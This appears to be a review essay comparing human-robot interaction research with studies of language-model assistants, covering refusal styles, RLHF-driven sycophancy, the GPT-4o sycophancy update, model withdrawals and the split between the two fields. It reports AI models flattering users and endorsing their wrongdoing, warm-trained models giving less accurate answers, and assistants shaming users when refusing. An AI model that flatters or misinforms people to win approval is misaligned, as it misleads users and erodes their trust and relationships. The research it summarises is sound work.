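Participants disagreed about whether the robot should also say that it was unable to do the task. Some wanted to know its limits or thought that hearing them would make the person stop insisting. Others thought that how well the robot could aim was irrelevant to whether it should throw coffee at someone. All of them had already read in the instructions what the robot could do, so people who don't know a machine's limits might find this information more useful.

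Participants considered all the orders wrong to some degree, and gave even the order involving the empty cup an average wrongness rating of 4.7 out of 7. The study therefore provides little evidence about requests that might be innocent. It also measured which refusal people liked best, but not whether any refusal changed their views about throwing coffee.

Moral reasons can also help a robot defend its own decisions. Hanson and colleagues summarise a 2023 study in which Malle and Phillips looked at robots in dilemmas where both acting and doing nothing might break a norm. Robots that appealed to a norm kept more trust and attracted less blame than robots that only explained accurately what had caused their decision.

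Suppose a care robot withholds a painkiller because it can't reach a doctor. It can explain the decision by giving that reason, or justify it by adding that it put the patient's safety ahead of their comfort. In three experiments with 3,596 participants, *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* found that justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even when people disagreed with what the robot had done.

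A robot that justifies itself in this way is answering criticism of its own conduct, whereas telling someone that their request was wrong criticizes them. These experiments are therefore good evidence for giving moral reasons but not for reproaching people.

### How assistants refuse

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on 200 harmful requests in 14 categories, from violent crime to specialised advice. The models refused 77% of the time, and another language model classified the refusals by the reason they gave.

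| Reason given | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Ethics, including harm and illegality | 70% |
| None | 23% |
| The model's own rules or policies | 6% |
| Inability | 1% |

People at work seem to do nearly the opposite. Bisel and Kramer (2014), in *Denying What Workers Believe Are Unethical Workplace Requests*, asked 234 working adults to respond to an unethical request from a supervisor, a colleague or a subordinate. The workers avoided openly moral reasons and tended to cite the organisation's policy. The comparison is rough, since few supervisors ask for anything as bad as the worst requests in the set. An employee has to go on working with the person they refuse, which is a good reason to cite policy instead.

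Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have also largely stopped apologising when they refuse. Those released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. This may be a smaller loss of courtesy than it seems, since *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (Zappavigna, 2025) concluded from the language of chatbot refusals that they regulate moral values despite their apologetic openings. Across the 16 models, 55% of refusals also offered help with something else, and 39% provided a safer alternative.

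Li and colleagues worry that models now sound morally superior to their users. The 70% figure overstates the problem, because any refusal that mentions harm or illegality counts as ethical. A warning that mixing two cleaning products gives off toxic gas would count, though few people would call it preaching.

More troublingly, Li and colleagues found that in about 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm, the model described the request or the intention behind it as wrong. They point out that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude, and that people in this situation may already feel ashamed. Even sympathy can sound like a judgement, as when one model refused to describe how to paralyse someone with a knife, then suggested that the user see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others.

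Li and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, not how users felt about it. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied how users react to denied requests in *As an AI language model, I cannot*. According to Li and colleagues, users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which users preferred safe general information to a direct, unexplained refusal.

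These results show that people dislike bare refusals, but not that they dislike moral reasons. The replies users preferred also gave more help, so users may have cared more about the help than the tone. To test whether moralising annoys people, researchers would have to compare equally helpful refusals that differ only in whether they judge the request. The complaint that assistants are preachy is plausible, but these results support it less than the complaint that they are unhelpful.

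### Why the two lines of research seem to conflict

Robot researchers recommend always stating the moral reason for a refusal, while Li and colleagues warn that moral judgement may shame or provoke users. They may disagree because the robot studies asked bystanders. Hanson and colleagues' participants watched a robot refuse somebody else, which was probably more pleasant than being corrected themselves because it did not threaten their self-image.

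This could explain why viewers liked moral reasons, though these studies did not compare viewers with requesters. It is a less convincing explanation of the effect on norms. In an earlier, written version of the experiment about the computers, participants imagined the robot asking them its question. Jackson and Williams found that the question affected their ratings much as it affected the ratings of people who watched the video. But people who imagine giving an order don't actually want the robot to carry it out.

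Bystanders sometimes see an assistant's refusal too. In a team's shared chat, colleagues may want to know why an assistant refused to hide an expense, while the person who asked would rather hear the reason in private.

Another explanation is that the robot requests were staged. A user who needs an answer and doesn't get it will probably be annoyed whatever the wording, whereas someone watching a video loses nothing. Robot researchers can't easily switch to real requests, because they considered it unethical to have participants ask for something the participants believed was immoral.

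Records of real conversations could show what users do after a refusal, such as arguing, rewording the request or giving up. Li and colleagues took 68 of their 200 requests from a collection of such records but used only the requests. Since worse requests probably get sterner refusals, researchers would have to compare similar requests that received different replies.

The distinction between clear and ambiguous wrongs has better support. Nobody has a good reason to pour hot coffee on a sleeping woman, but a shop owner has a good reason to ask how shoplifters work, and an assistant that replies that stealing is wrong insults an honest user. The Battleship study included a clearly wrong request, involving a wallet, and an ambiguous one, for a hint. In earlier tests by the same team, opinions about asking for a hint were spread evenly from permissible to impermissible. People found a rebuke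 too harsh for the request for a hint, but not for the one about the wallet.

Ambiguity can't explain everything, because Li and colleagues chose requests that a standard safety classification labels unsafe. They object to moral judgement in the self-harm cases because the user may be vulnerable, and this objection would hold even if everyone agreed about the act.

The recommendations conflict less if we distinguish giving a reason from reproaching the user. An assistant can refuse to write a phishing email because the recipients would lose money, without commenting on the user's character. It can ask the shop owner what the information is for. That question implies that the assistant may be willing to help, which is true in this case. If someone asks about self-harm, it can offer support and refuse to describe methods without calling the request wrong.

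The robot studies don't show whether people would be satisfied with a reason without a moral judgement. In Hanson and colleagues' videos, the moral refusals named a consequence for Gabbie and also called it wrong, so participants could not choose either alone.

### Testing the effect on an assistant

In 2019, Jackson and Williams said it was unknown whether assistants such as Siri could also weaken people's norms. The research on assistants described above does not answer this question, because the taxonomy covers only what models write, and ratings of frustration or usefulness measure what people think of a reply, not what they think of the act they asked for help with.

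A better test would use a request that is wrong but minor enough for participants to make themselves, such as asking an assistant for a fake product review. Participants would first rate how acceptable 20 acts are, with writing fake reviews included among them so that it did not stand out. A week later, they would request the review, get one of five replies at random and rate the acts again.

| Reply to the request | What it would help to measure |
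|---|---|
| An error message | The effect of making the request |
| "Should it have four stars or five?" | The effect of implied willingness |
| "I can't help with that." | The effect of a bare refusal |
| "It would mislead buyers, so I won't write it." | The effect of a reason |
| "You shouldn't ask for that. It's wrong." | The effect of a reproach |

If implied willingness weakens the norm, participants should find fake reviews more acceptable after the question about stars than after the error message. If the two groups change equally, making the request alone probably explains the change. The reason and the reproach may affect views of fake reviews equally, as the two replies did in the Battleship study. If so, a designer could choose whichever users resent less.

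A sixth group should get the review it asked for, because the 16 models complied fully with 17% of the harmful requests, and real help may do more than a question to make an act seem acceptable. Other participants could read someone else's conversation to test whether bystanders react differently. Repeating the experiment with a Pepper robot that used the same words would show whether a body matters.

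The experiment would have to be much larger than the robot studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one about the computers, researchers would need about 64 people per group. For an effect a quarter as large, they would need about 250 per group, or roughly 3,000 people in total if six replies were each shown to one group of requesters and one of bystanders. Planning for the smaller effect would be sensible because small experiments tend to overestimate effects.

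Researchers should also measure behaviour, which Jackson and Williams did not do. At the end of a study, they could offer participants a small bonus for reviewing a product they have never used, and count how many accept. The reviews would never appear online, so they would mislead nobody. Researchers could wait a month before making the offer to half the participants, which would show whether any effect lasts.

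## Scale, frequent updates and training on user approval

In most robot experiments, one person interacts with one machine whose behaviour the researchers fixed in advance. A deployed assistant, by contrast, is one model that answers a vast number of people. Its developers may have trained it on those people's approval, and they can change it between conversations. Each difference can alter what a robot finding implies for an assistant, even when the underlying psychology is the same.

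### Small effects on very many people

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025, all with the same default personality. At that scale, an effect too small to detect in a laboratory study can still matter.

Suppose that half of the people who quarrel with a friend would apologise within a week, and that an assistant's advice lowers this to 48%. In a study of 40 people, 20 of whom consult the assistant, we would expect 9.6 apologies from those who consult it and 10 from the rest. Chance alone typically shifts that gap by about three people, so the study would almost certainly miss the effect. Researchers would need about 9,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But if a million people took the advice, there would be 20,000 fewer apologies.

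Small samples made more sense in robot studies. A robot with the same influence that reached 500 people would prevent only ten apologies, so an effect too small to detect without thousands of participants would rarely have mattered.

Friends give biased advice too, but their biases differ. Suppose a million people each asked a different friend, and each friend's advice raised or lowered the chance of an apology by two percentage points at random. The shifts would nearly cancel out, typically adding or removing about 20 apologies in total. If everyone instead asked a single model whose advice shifted the chance by two points in the same direction, it would add or remove about 20,000. The real difference is smaller, because friends share some biases and a model doesn't give everyone identical advice.

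Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that researchers should study language models as social actors. They mean that models' answers influence people's decisions, which add up to norms and collective outcomes, not that models are conscious or morally responsible. Their claim differs from CASA's, which is about how people treat computers. It is also very broad, since even a traffic light influences what people do.

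The research they propose is more useful than the label. They want researchers to give many models the same dilemmas, compare the advice, and then follow what people do with it over time and across populations. They predict that models with similar training will give correlated advice, and say large differences between models would count against the prediction. If they are right, asking a second assistant would be a weaker check than it seems.

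Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's argument, like the example about apologies, also depends on people acting on the advice. They acknowledge that existing studies don't show that people widely adopt AI recommendations in important decisions with little checking. Most of those studies measured intentions or self-reported use. They also note that AI advice can help people who have no access to an expert, so the harm depends on what advice people would otherwise get.

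### How approval can reward flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. It can arise from a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences as a score, and then train the assistant to give answers that score highly. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, those answers score higher and the assistant learns to agree more often.

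Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this process mathematically. In the idealised version, training reweights every possible answer according to its reward:

*new probability is proportional to old probability × e^(β × reward)*

β stands for how strongly the training favours high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model initially agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Suppose also that people prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the standard formula for turning preferences into rewards, the reward for agreeing is about 0.41 higher than the reward for correcting (the natural logarithm of 60/40). For simplicity, all agreeing answers get the same reward.

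| Strength of training (β) | How often the model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 4 | 68% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If that rate had been 1%, training at the highest strength in the table would have raised it to only 5%.

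Whether training on user approval produces flattery depends on people's preferences, and it reduces sycophancy if they prefer to be corrected. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they considered.

They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would hold agreement at 30%. This would prevent training from adding flattery, but the model would still agree with the false belief as often as before.

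In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. That was an early assessment, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

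The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. Asking users whether they liked the model was a poor way to find this fault, because the model had become too good at pleasing them.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. Because everyone was on one model, the mistake spread widely but could also be corrected quickly. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch.

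### What flattery does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

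| Rating from 1 to 7 | Difference with the endorsing model |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.61 |

People therefore preferred the model that made them less willing to reconcile. The study had no neutral model, so some of the difference may come from the criticism the other group received. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral model because people often took neutral replies as approval.

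In related experiments with written scenarios, neither a warm, human-like style nor saying that the reply came from a person significantly changed the effect on people's judgement. Removing human-like cues from an assistant would therefore probably do little to reduce this harm. A robot that flattered people in the same words might well have a similar effect, though the experiments did not test robots.

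In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model every other day for three weeks, or to use no AI. Afterwards, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with others.

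This difference was 0.2 standard deviations. A 40-person study comparing the two models would have had only about a one in ten chance of detecting it. Whether it matters across a population depends partly on whether it lasts or grows after three weeks and whether people eventually act on it.

Letting users choose a model may not help. When 500 people tried all three models without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They more often said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model more often cited objective advice.

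Not every chatbot experiment finds such effects. In a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, cited in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect. Heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, but they chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

### Training a model to be warm

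Developers can make a model more sycophantic without using approval ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

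| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models did worst in situations where people may most need accurate answers, such as when a sad user is mistaken about a medical question. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the first of these averages is below that range and the other three are near the bottom.

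To check whether any extra training would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending on the model and the type of message. Warmth is therefore a more likely cause than retraining itself, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

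Merely instructing models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects. Kadambi and colleagues used such instructions in their experiment, and people trusted the warmer chatbots more. A product could therefore gain trust while becoming less accurate, and both changes would worsen calibration. Neither study measured both changes in the same model.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, as a good therapist does. They tested neither. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried a similar change to the training data, pairing disagreeable users with warm, calming replies. They aimed to make warm models harder to manipulate into producing harmful content, so their work doesn't show whether the method also reduces sycophancy.

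### When the model changes

Someone who has used a machine for months has learned something about when to trust it, but an update can make that knowledge out of date. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It did not announce the one that made the model sycophantic in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Users may not notice such a change for some time. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of a user's questions wrong before an update and 15% afterwards, and the user checks ten answers a month. In the first month after the update, there is a 54% chance that those ten answers will contain at most one error, as was usual before.

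Standard tests may miss the change too. Four of the five warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, though they made more errors elsewhere. A company could truthfully report that an update preserved performance on those tests even if it left a user who relied on the model for medical questions worse off.

Withdrawing a model is much more visible. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, then temporarily restored it for paying users after a backlash, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Early in 2026 it announced that it was ending developers' access to GPT-4o. Users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o.

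*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment in 402 (27%) of 1,482 posts from the campaign. One Japanese user, quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), compared the old model to a friend and said they had "cried all morning". Other users had practical complaints. They had learned GPT-4o's quirks and developed workarounds, and the change made that effort worthless.

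Users also objected when a model's behavior changed under the same name. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts and has a category for complaints about routing, system settings and safety mechanisms that changed how a model behaved. These posts come from people upset enough to write, so they show what users can lose but not how many ChatGPT users felt that way.

Updates also cause problems for researchers. A study of an assistant describes one version, and once the provider withdraws that version, nobody else can repeat the experiment. Researchers can avoid this by using models that anyone can download and keep, though most people use other products.

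### How close robotics comes

Robotics researchers have arguably faced versions of these problems before. In long-term home studies, people live with a robot until its novelty wears off, which is closer to how people use assistants than a ten-minute laboratory session is. These studies are a good model for measuring how trust develops, provided that researchers can separate the effects of experience from those of updates. If trust in an assistant falls after three months, either could be responsible. Researchers could recruit new users at that point and compare them with the experienced ones, since both groups would be using the same version.

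Robots that adapt to their users are a closer parallel to assistants trained on user approval. If a robot learns from a household's praise, it could learn to flatter for the same reason an assistant does. However, each household would influence only its own robot. When a provider trains one model on ratings from millions of people, even users who dislike flattery get more of it. Robot research can help explain how flattery develops, but it offers little evidence about the effects when so many people share one model.

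The closest parallel is how owners reacted when robots were discontinued. In Japan, some owners of Sony's Aibo robot dogs held funerals for them after the company stopped offering repairs. Their grief resembles that in the #keep4o posts, which suggests that such attachment requires neither a body nor fluent language. But an Aibo behaved as before until it broke. Jibo, a home robot that relied on its maker's servers, is a better comparison because the company could remotely disable much of what it did. Still, Jibo's owners knew they were losing something, whereas users whose assistant changes overnight may keep trusting it as if it were the same.

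## Why the two research communities stayed apart

Human-robot interaction (HRI) researchers and language-model researchers have worked on many of the same problems, often without using each other's results. Someone comparing Jibo's owners with the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, for example, has to search two sets of journals and conferences. Several explanations are plausible, but some fit the evidence better than others.

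### How far apart they are

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the two communities cite each other, which would be the best evidence of their separation. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It analyses 1,156 articles that measured people's trust in AI and the 36,306 works they cite, and describes the research as fragmented, partly because researchers mean different things by trust. But its search grouped robots with recommender systems and self-driving cars, and its articles end in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, while most research on language-model assistants is more recent.

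Reference lists provide a little direct evidence. In the paper introducing NormGym, Li and colleagues say that a care robot could face the same challenge as a new employee at a care home. Malle and colleagues had published a procedure for teaching norms to a hospital robot six years earlier, but none of the 55 works cited in the NormGym paper is about teaching norms to robots. One comes from a robotics journal, but the paper uses it only for the mathematics of planning under uncertainty. Wynn and colleagues cite 50 works, including law, sociology and studies of how children imitate adults, but no research on robot norms.

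This is a very small sample. The two papers share two authors, including Gillian Hadfield, so they are closer to one observation than two. A missing citation doesn't prove that the authors hadn't read the work, since they may have thought it irrelevant. Robot researchers have tested language models on norms, as in SNIC. On this evidence, robot researchers pay more attention to language models than language-model researchers pay to robots.

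The split looks narrower in research on trust. Benk and colleagues, like robot researchers, use Lee and See's review of trust in automation as a starting point, and Gulati and Oliver dispute ideas from the same tradition when they write about chatbots.

### Conferences, funding and vocabulary

Researchers often decide what to read by choosing which conferences and journals to search. *Position* (2024), a review of research on human–AI alignment, started from 34,190 papers, mainly from conferences on human–computer interaction, language processing and machine learning. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes another review, for which an expert in human–robot interaction (HRI) helped identify the field's top venues, two conferences and two journals. None of the four is on the alignment review's list. Lack of access doesn't explain their absence,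 because the alignment review searched the library of the Association for Computing Machinery, which co-sponsors the main HRI conference.

The specialised robot venues are easy to miss, even for people looking for robot studies. The neuro-inclusive AI review began with citation rankings in robotics and human–computer interaction, and added four human–robot interaction venues only after talking to an expert. Wang and colleagues also consulted experts before adding the *International Journal of Social Robotics* to their search. They also required peer review, and stopped using Google Scholar partly because it returned so many unreviewed manuscripts. Requiring peer review makes sense for a systematic review, but it excludes much of the newest language-model research, which is often released first as preprints.

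The two communities also have different funders, at least in the few papers that name them. A 2026 set of HRI reporting guidelines acknowledges funding from the US National Science Foundation, American military research offices and a British public research council. The NormGym team received money from a university professorship and from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. This is too little evidence to establish a pattern, and having different funders wouldn't prevent researchers from reading each other's papers.

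Differences in vocabulary probably matter more. Malle, Bello and Scheutz wrote about "norm competence", so a search for the exact phrase "normative competence" could miss their paper. Researchers who use the same phrase may also mean different things by it. The philosopher Seth Lazar, a co-author of *Blind Refusal*, defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons (Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*), whereas Hadfield's definition is about detecting sanctions and adjusting to them. Lazar and Hadfield both work at Johns Hopkins University, so institutional distance can't be the only reason their definitions differ.

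### Pace, methods and aims

HRI research often takes longer to publish than a language model stays current. The reporting guidelines came out of a workshop at the 2024 HRI conference. The journal received them in January 2025 and published them a year later. Wang and colleagues searched for papers in July 2025 and presented their review in April 2026. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model between those dates. The NormGym team, by contrast, tested Claude Opus 5 within about two months of its release.

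The fast pace of language-model development helps explain why language-model researchers might dismiss a robot study that used GPT-3.5, but not why they would overlook the robot norm research of 2015 to 2020, which didn't depend on any language model and so could not go out of date in the same way.

Differences in method better explain the separation in research on norms. The customers in NormGym's café are simple programs, so researchers can learn little from them about how care-home residents feel about a robot. Nor would a study of 30 people's reactions to one robot help much in comparing seven models. The methods differ less in research on trust and flattery, because language-model researchers also run large experiments with people, as Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did to study sycophancy.

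Different aims may best explain the missing citations. Malle and colleagues wanted a robot to know the real rules of one hospital. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn rules it had never seen, so they invented arbitrary ones. A table of a hospital's norms would not help a model pass that test. But the robot researchers also described how people learn norms from behaviour and disapproval, and that work is directly relevant to NormGym.

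### Scarecrows and wasted time

Some researchers have also had a low opinion of the other side's technology. In *Scarecrows in Oz*, Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2023) propose that HRI researchers treat language models as "scarecrows", after the brainless character in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. A scarecrow is a stand-in module that lets researchers get a whole robot working before they have built every part properly, much as the hidden operator does in a Wizard of Oz study.

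The main example is DIARC, a robot architecture that has to translate sentences into logic before it can reason about them. To set up this translation, a student who wants to study emotion or moral reasoning must first learn a difficult grammar formalism. With a suitable prompt, ChatGPT can do the translation instead, so the student can concentrate on the research that interests them.

Williams and colleagues object to simply putting ChatGPT in charge of a robot's conversation. They say that language models assert falsehoods confidently, repeat racist and sexist stereotypes, and produce text without regard for whether it is true. They consider these faults especially dangerous in robots because robots are persuasive. Tom Williams also worked on the experiments in which a robot's question made damaging a computer seem more acceptable. They add that when a company keeps its model secret, researchers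 who use it can't tell what their results depend on.

Some of these criticisms have held up better than others. Williams and colleagues wrote that language models are not designed to be accurate or to follow norms. Developers have since trained models extensively for both, and by 2025 the best models could predict Americans' ratings of everyday behaviour better than nearly any individual could. The criticism about secrecy still holds, as OpenAI showed in 2025 when it changed GPT-4o without announcing it.

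The scarecrow label is also less dismissive than it sounds, because Williams and colleagues don't apply it to a language model that meets the researcher's needs and is the best available tool for the job. By that standard, some uses of language models probably no longer count as scarecrows, since no hand-built table of norms covers nearly as many situations as a language model does.

Wang and colleagues found 86 studies of robots using language models that met their strict criteria, and they describe the area as growing quickly since 2021. We would expect few such studies if attitudes like the scarecrow view had kept the communities apart. The view may have had a subtler effect, because someone who regards a model as a temporary part has little reason to read about how it learned social norms.

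On the other side, Lazar recalls that before about mid-2022 he mostly thought technical work on machine ethics was "a waste of time". He considered some proposals ludicrous, such as translating Kant's categorical imperative into a programming language or training a system on people's verdicts about runaway trolleys. He also thought the systems of the time were nowhere near able to perceive what matters morally in a situation. In 2019 he worked on a small project about AI and moral skill, and the systems performed so badly that even minimal competence seemed out of reach. His first conversations with ChatGPT changed his mind.

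This is one philosopher's recollection of machine ethics, a field that only partly overlaps with HRI. His examples also don't describe the work of Malle and colleagues, who asked people in a community what they expect of one another. But the robot researchers agreed with him about perception. In 2019, Malle, Bello and Scheutz considered the necessary scene understanding out of reach. People who cared about what AI could do at the time therefore had a fair reason to skip this literature. That reason is much weaker now, but people who skipped the literature then may never have gone back to it.

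### How good the robot evidence is

Language-model researchers have some excuse for ignoring robot studies, because some of the evidence is poor. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022) concludes that human-robot interaction experiments often have the same problems that led to psychology's replication crisis, including small samples, too little theory and incomplete reports. One large psychology project tried to reproduce 100 published findings and succeeded with only 39.

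The studies reviewed in *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020) show how small the field's samples are, with an average of 44.7 participants. *Crisis Ahead?* cites an average effect in social psychology equivalent to about 0.43 standard deviations between two groups. If the effects of robots are typically that large, the number of participants strongly affects a study's chance of detecting them.

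| Participants, in two equal groups | Chance of detecting the effect | Smallest difference that reaches significance |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 29% | 0.61 standard deviations |
| 100 | 57% | 0.40 |
| 172 | 80% | 0.30 |

A study with 44 people would miss this effect about seven times in ten. When it did find a significant difference in the right direction, it would overstate the effect by at least 40%, because only differences of at least 0.61 would be significant. Studies in which every participant meets both versions of a robot usually need fewer people, so the table's figures are too pessimistic for them. Researchers can do this calculation before they recruit anyone, but most papers at recent HRI conferences did not report doing it, according to an article that Thill of Radboud University co-wrote.

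Measuring many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a new gesture has no effect, and researchers test it on five independent ratings, such as how friendly and how intelligent the robot seems. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, there is a 23% chance that at least one rating will show a significant difference.

Some HRI findings have not replicated. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) mentions a significant effect that disappeared with a larger sample. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions repeat experiments with adequate samples that did not reproduce the original result. Both may be describing the same case, so they are weak evidence about how often this happens. The second paper's title points to a newer problem, since a language model may have written some of the answers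 to an online questionnaire. This could affect both studies in which people watch videos of robots online and online studies of assistants.

Small samples can also hide real effects. *AI Apology* (2024) lists ten studies of apologies by robots and other AI systems that reported non-significant results, and suggests that low statistical power partly explains them. But Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis found almost no overall effect, so some of those ten results may be correct.

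When a hidden operator controls the robot and participants are new to it, a study's results can still be true, but they apply only to people who have just met a machine that seems to understand everything.

Tests of language models have weaknesses of their own, including samples that are smaller than they look. Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 11 percentage points in NormGym's café. Each model had 150 test episodes there, but these covered only 50 norms, with three episodes each, and a model that misunderstood a norm would tend to fail all three. If the three always succeeded or failed together, chance could easily produce a gap that large. NormGym therefore doesn't settle which of the two models is better at learning norms.

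Small changes to a test can also produce very different scores. In Wynn and colleagues' debates, one combination of model and module included a required star symbol 79% of the time but never included a required star emoji. A researcher who tested only one of these would have reached the wrong conclusion about the system. Where robot researchers use a hidden person to play the machine, language-model researchers often use another model to grade the answers. Li and colleagues did this to score the models' guesses about each norm, then asked 30 people to check 300 of the grades. The people's median rating of their agreement with the grades was 4 out of 5, which is good but leaves room for errors.

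It would be hard to justify ignoring either kind of research as poor quality. Robot researchers know more about how people behave around machines, but their studies often have too few participants to measure the size of an effect. Language-model researchers can repeat a test thousands of times, but the test may have little to do with what happens in an office or a care home.

### Where the communities meet

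The two communities share some history in training programs on people's preferences. In 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone described TAMER, a method in which a person trains a program by signalling approval or disapproval while it acts. With the social roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, they later used it to train a physical robot. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. People chose the better of two short clips about 900 times, and the program learned its goal from these choices.

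Three members of the 2017 team later helped write one of the first papers to apply the method to language models, and Wynn and colleagues cite that paper. Developers still use versions of the method to train assistants. But the backflipping robot existed only in a simulator, and nobody interacted with it in person. So although the two fields share a training method, this doesn't mean that language-model researchers ever took up HRI's findings about people.

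The clearest recent contact came from the robot side, when Wang and colleagues presented their review of 86 studies at CHI, a human–computer interaction conference that the alignment review searched. A future alignment review that searches the same venues would therefore find at least some robot research. Wang and colleagues describe the studies as largely exploratory, with set-ups and measures so varied that the results are hard to combine.

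Robot researchers have also begun to agree on how to report their use of language models. Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2026) based their *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction* on a workshop with more than 30 people. They identify five groups who need information about the model inside a robot.

| Who needs the information | What they should learn |
|---|---|
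| Other researchers | The model, data and prompts, in enough detail to repeat the study, and the ethical risks |
| Engineers | What the model depends on, what it produces and how it fails |
| Users | How the model influences the robot's behaviour, and the risks to them |
| People who choose robots for others, such as hospital managers | The same, including risks to people they don't know |
| Lawyers and regulators | Ethical risks and legal questions |

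Matuszek and colleagues don't test whether the guidelines improve research, and they leave out bystanders, who can't avoid a robot in a corridor as easily as they can avoid someone else's chatbot. But the guidelines address a real gap, because nobody reported where the model's training data came from in any of the papers they reviewed. Matuszek and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the advice applies to machine learning in general. Researchers studying assistants could follow most of it unchanged, and their work would benefit, because machine-learning researchers did not routinely report a model's exact version and prompts, as Williams and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

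*Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?* (2025) describes a form for HRI studies in general, on which authors would record the details of their study when they submit a paper. Nine researchers who reviewed the form thought it would be valuable, but it is unclear whether busy authors would fill it in carefully.

Some robot researchers now test language models directly on questions from HRI. Matuszek and colleagues cite HRI studies that found limits in models' ability to infer what people think and reason about morality. Wachowiak and colleagues compared models' judgements of robot behaviour with people's. But the models in these studies are often small, or out of date by the time anyone reads the results.

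### When separation makes sense

Some of the separation saves researchers time, since nobody can read everything. Wang and colleagues excluded chatbots because they wanted to know what a body adds. Some robot problems, such as keeping a comfortable distance from people, don't arise for a text assistant.

This defence works only where the problems differ. It is hard to apply to research on whether people notice a machine's mistakes or how a newcomer learns a group's rules. A team that started from Malle, Bello and Scheutz's advice to ask people about their norms might have let the newcomer ask a question in one version of the café.
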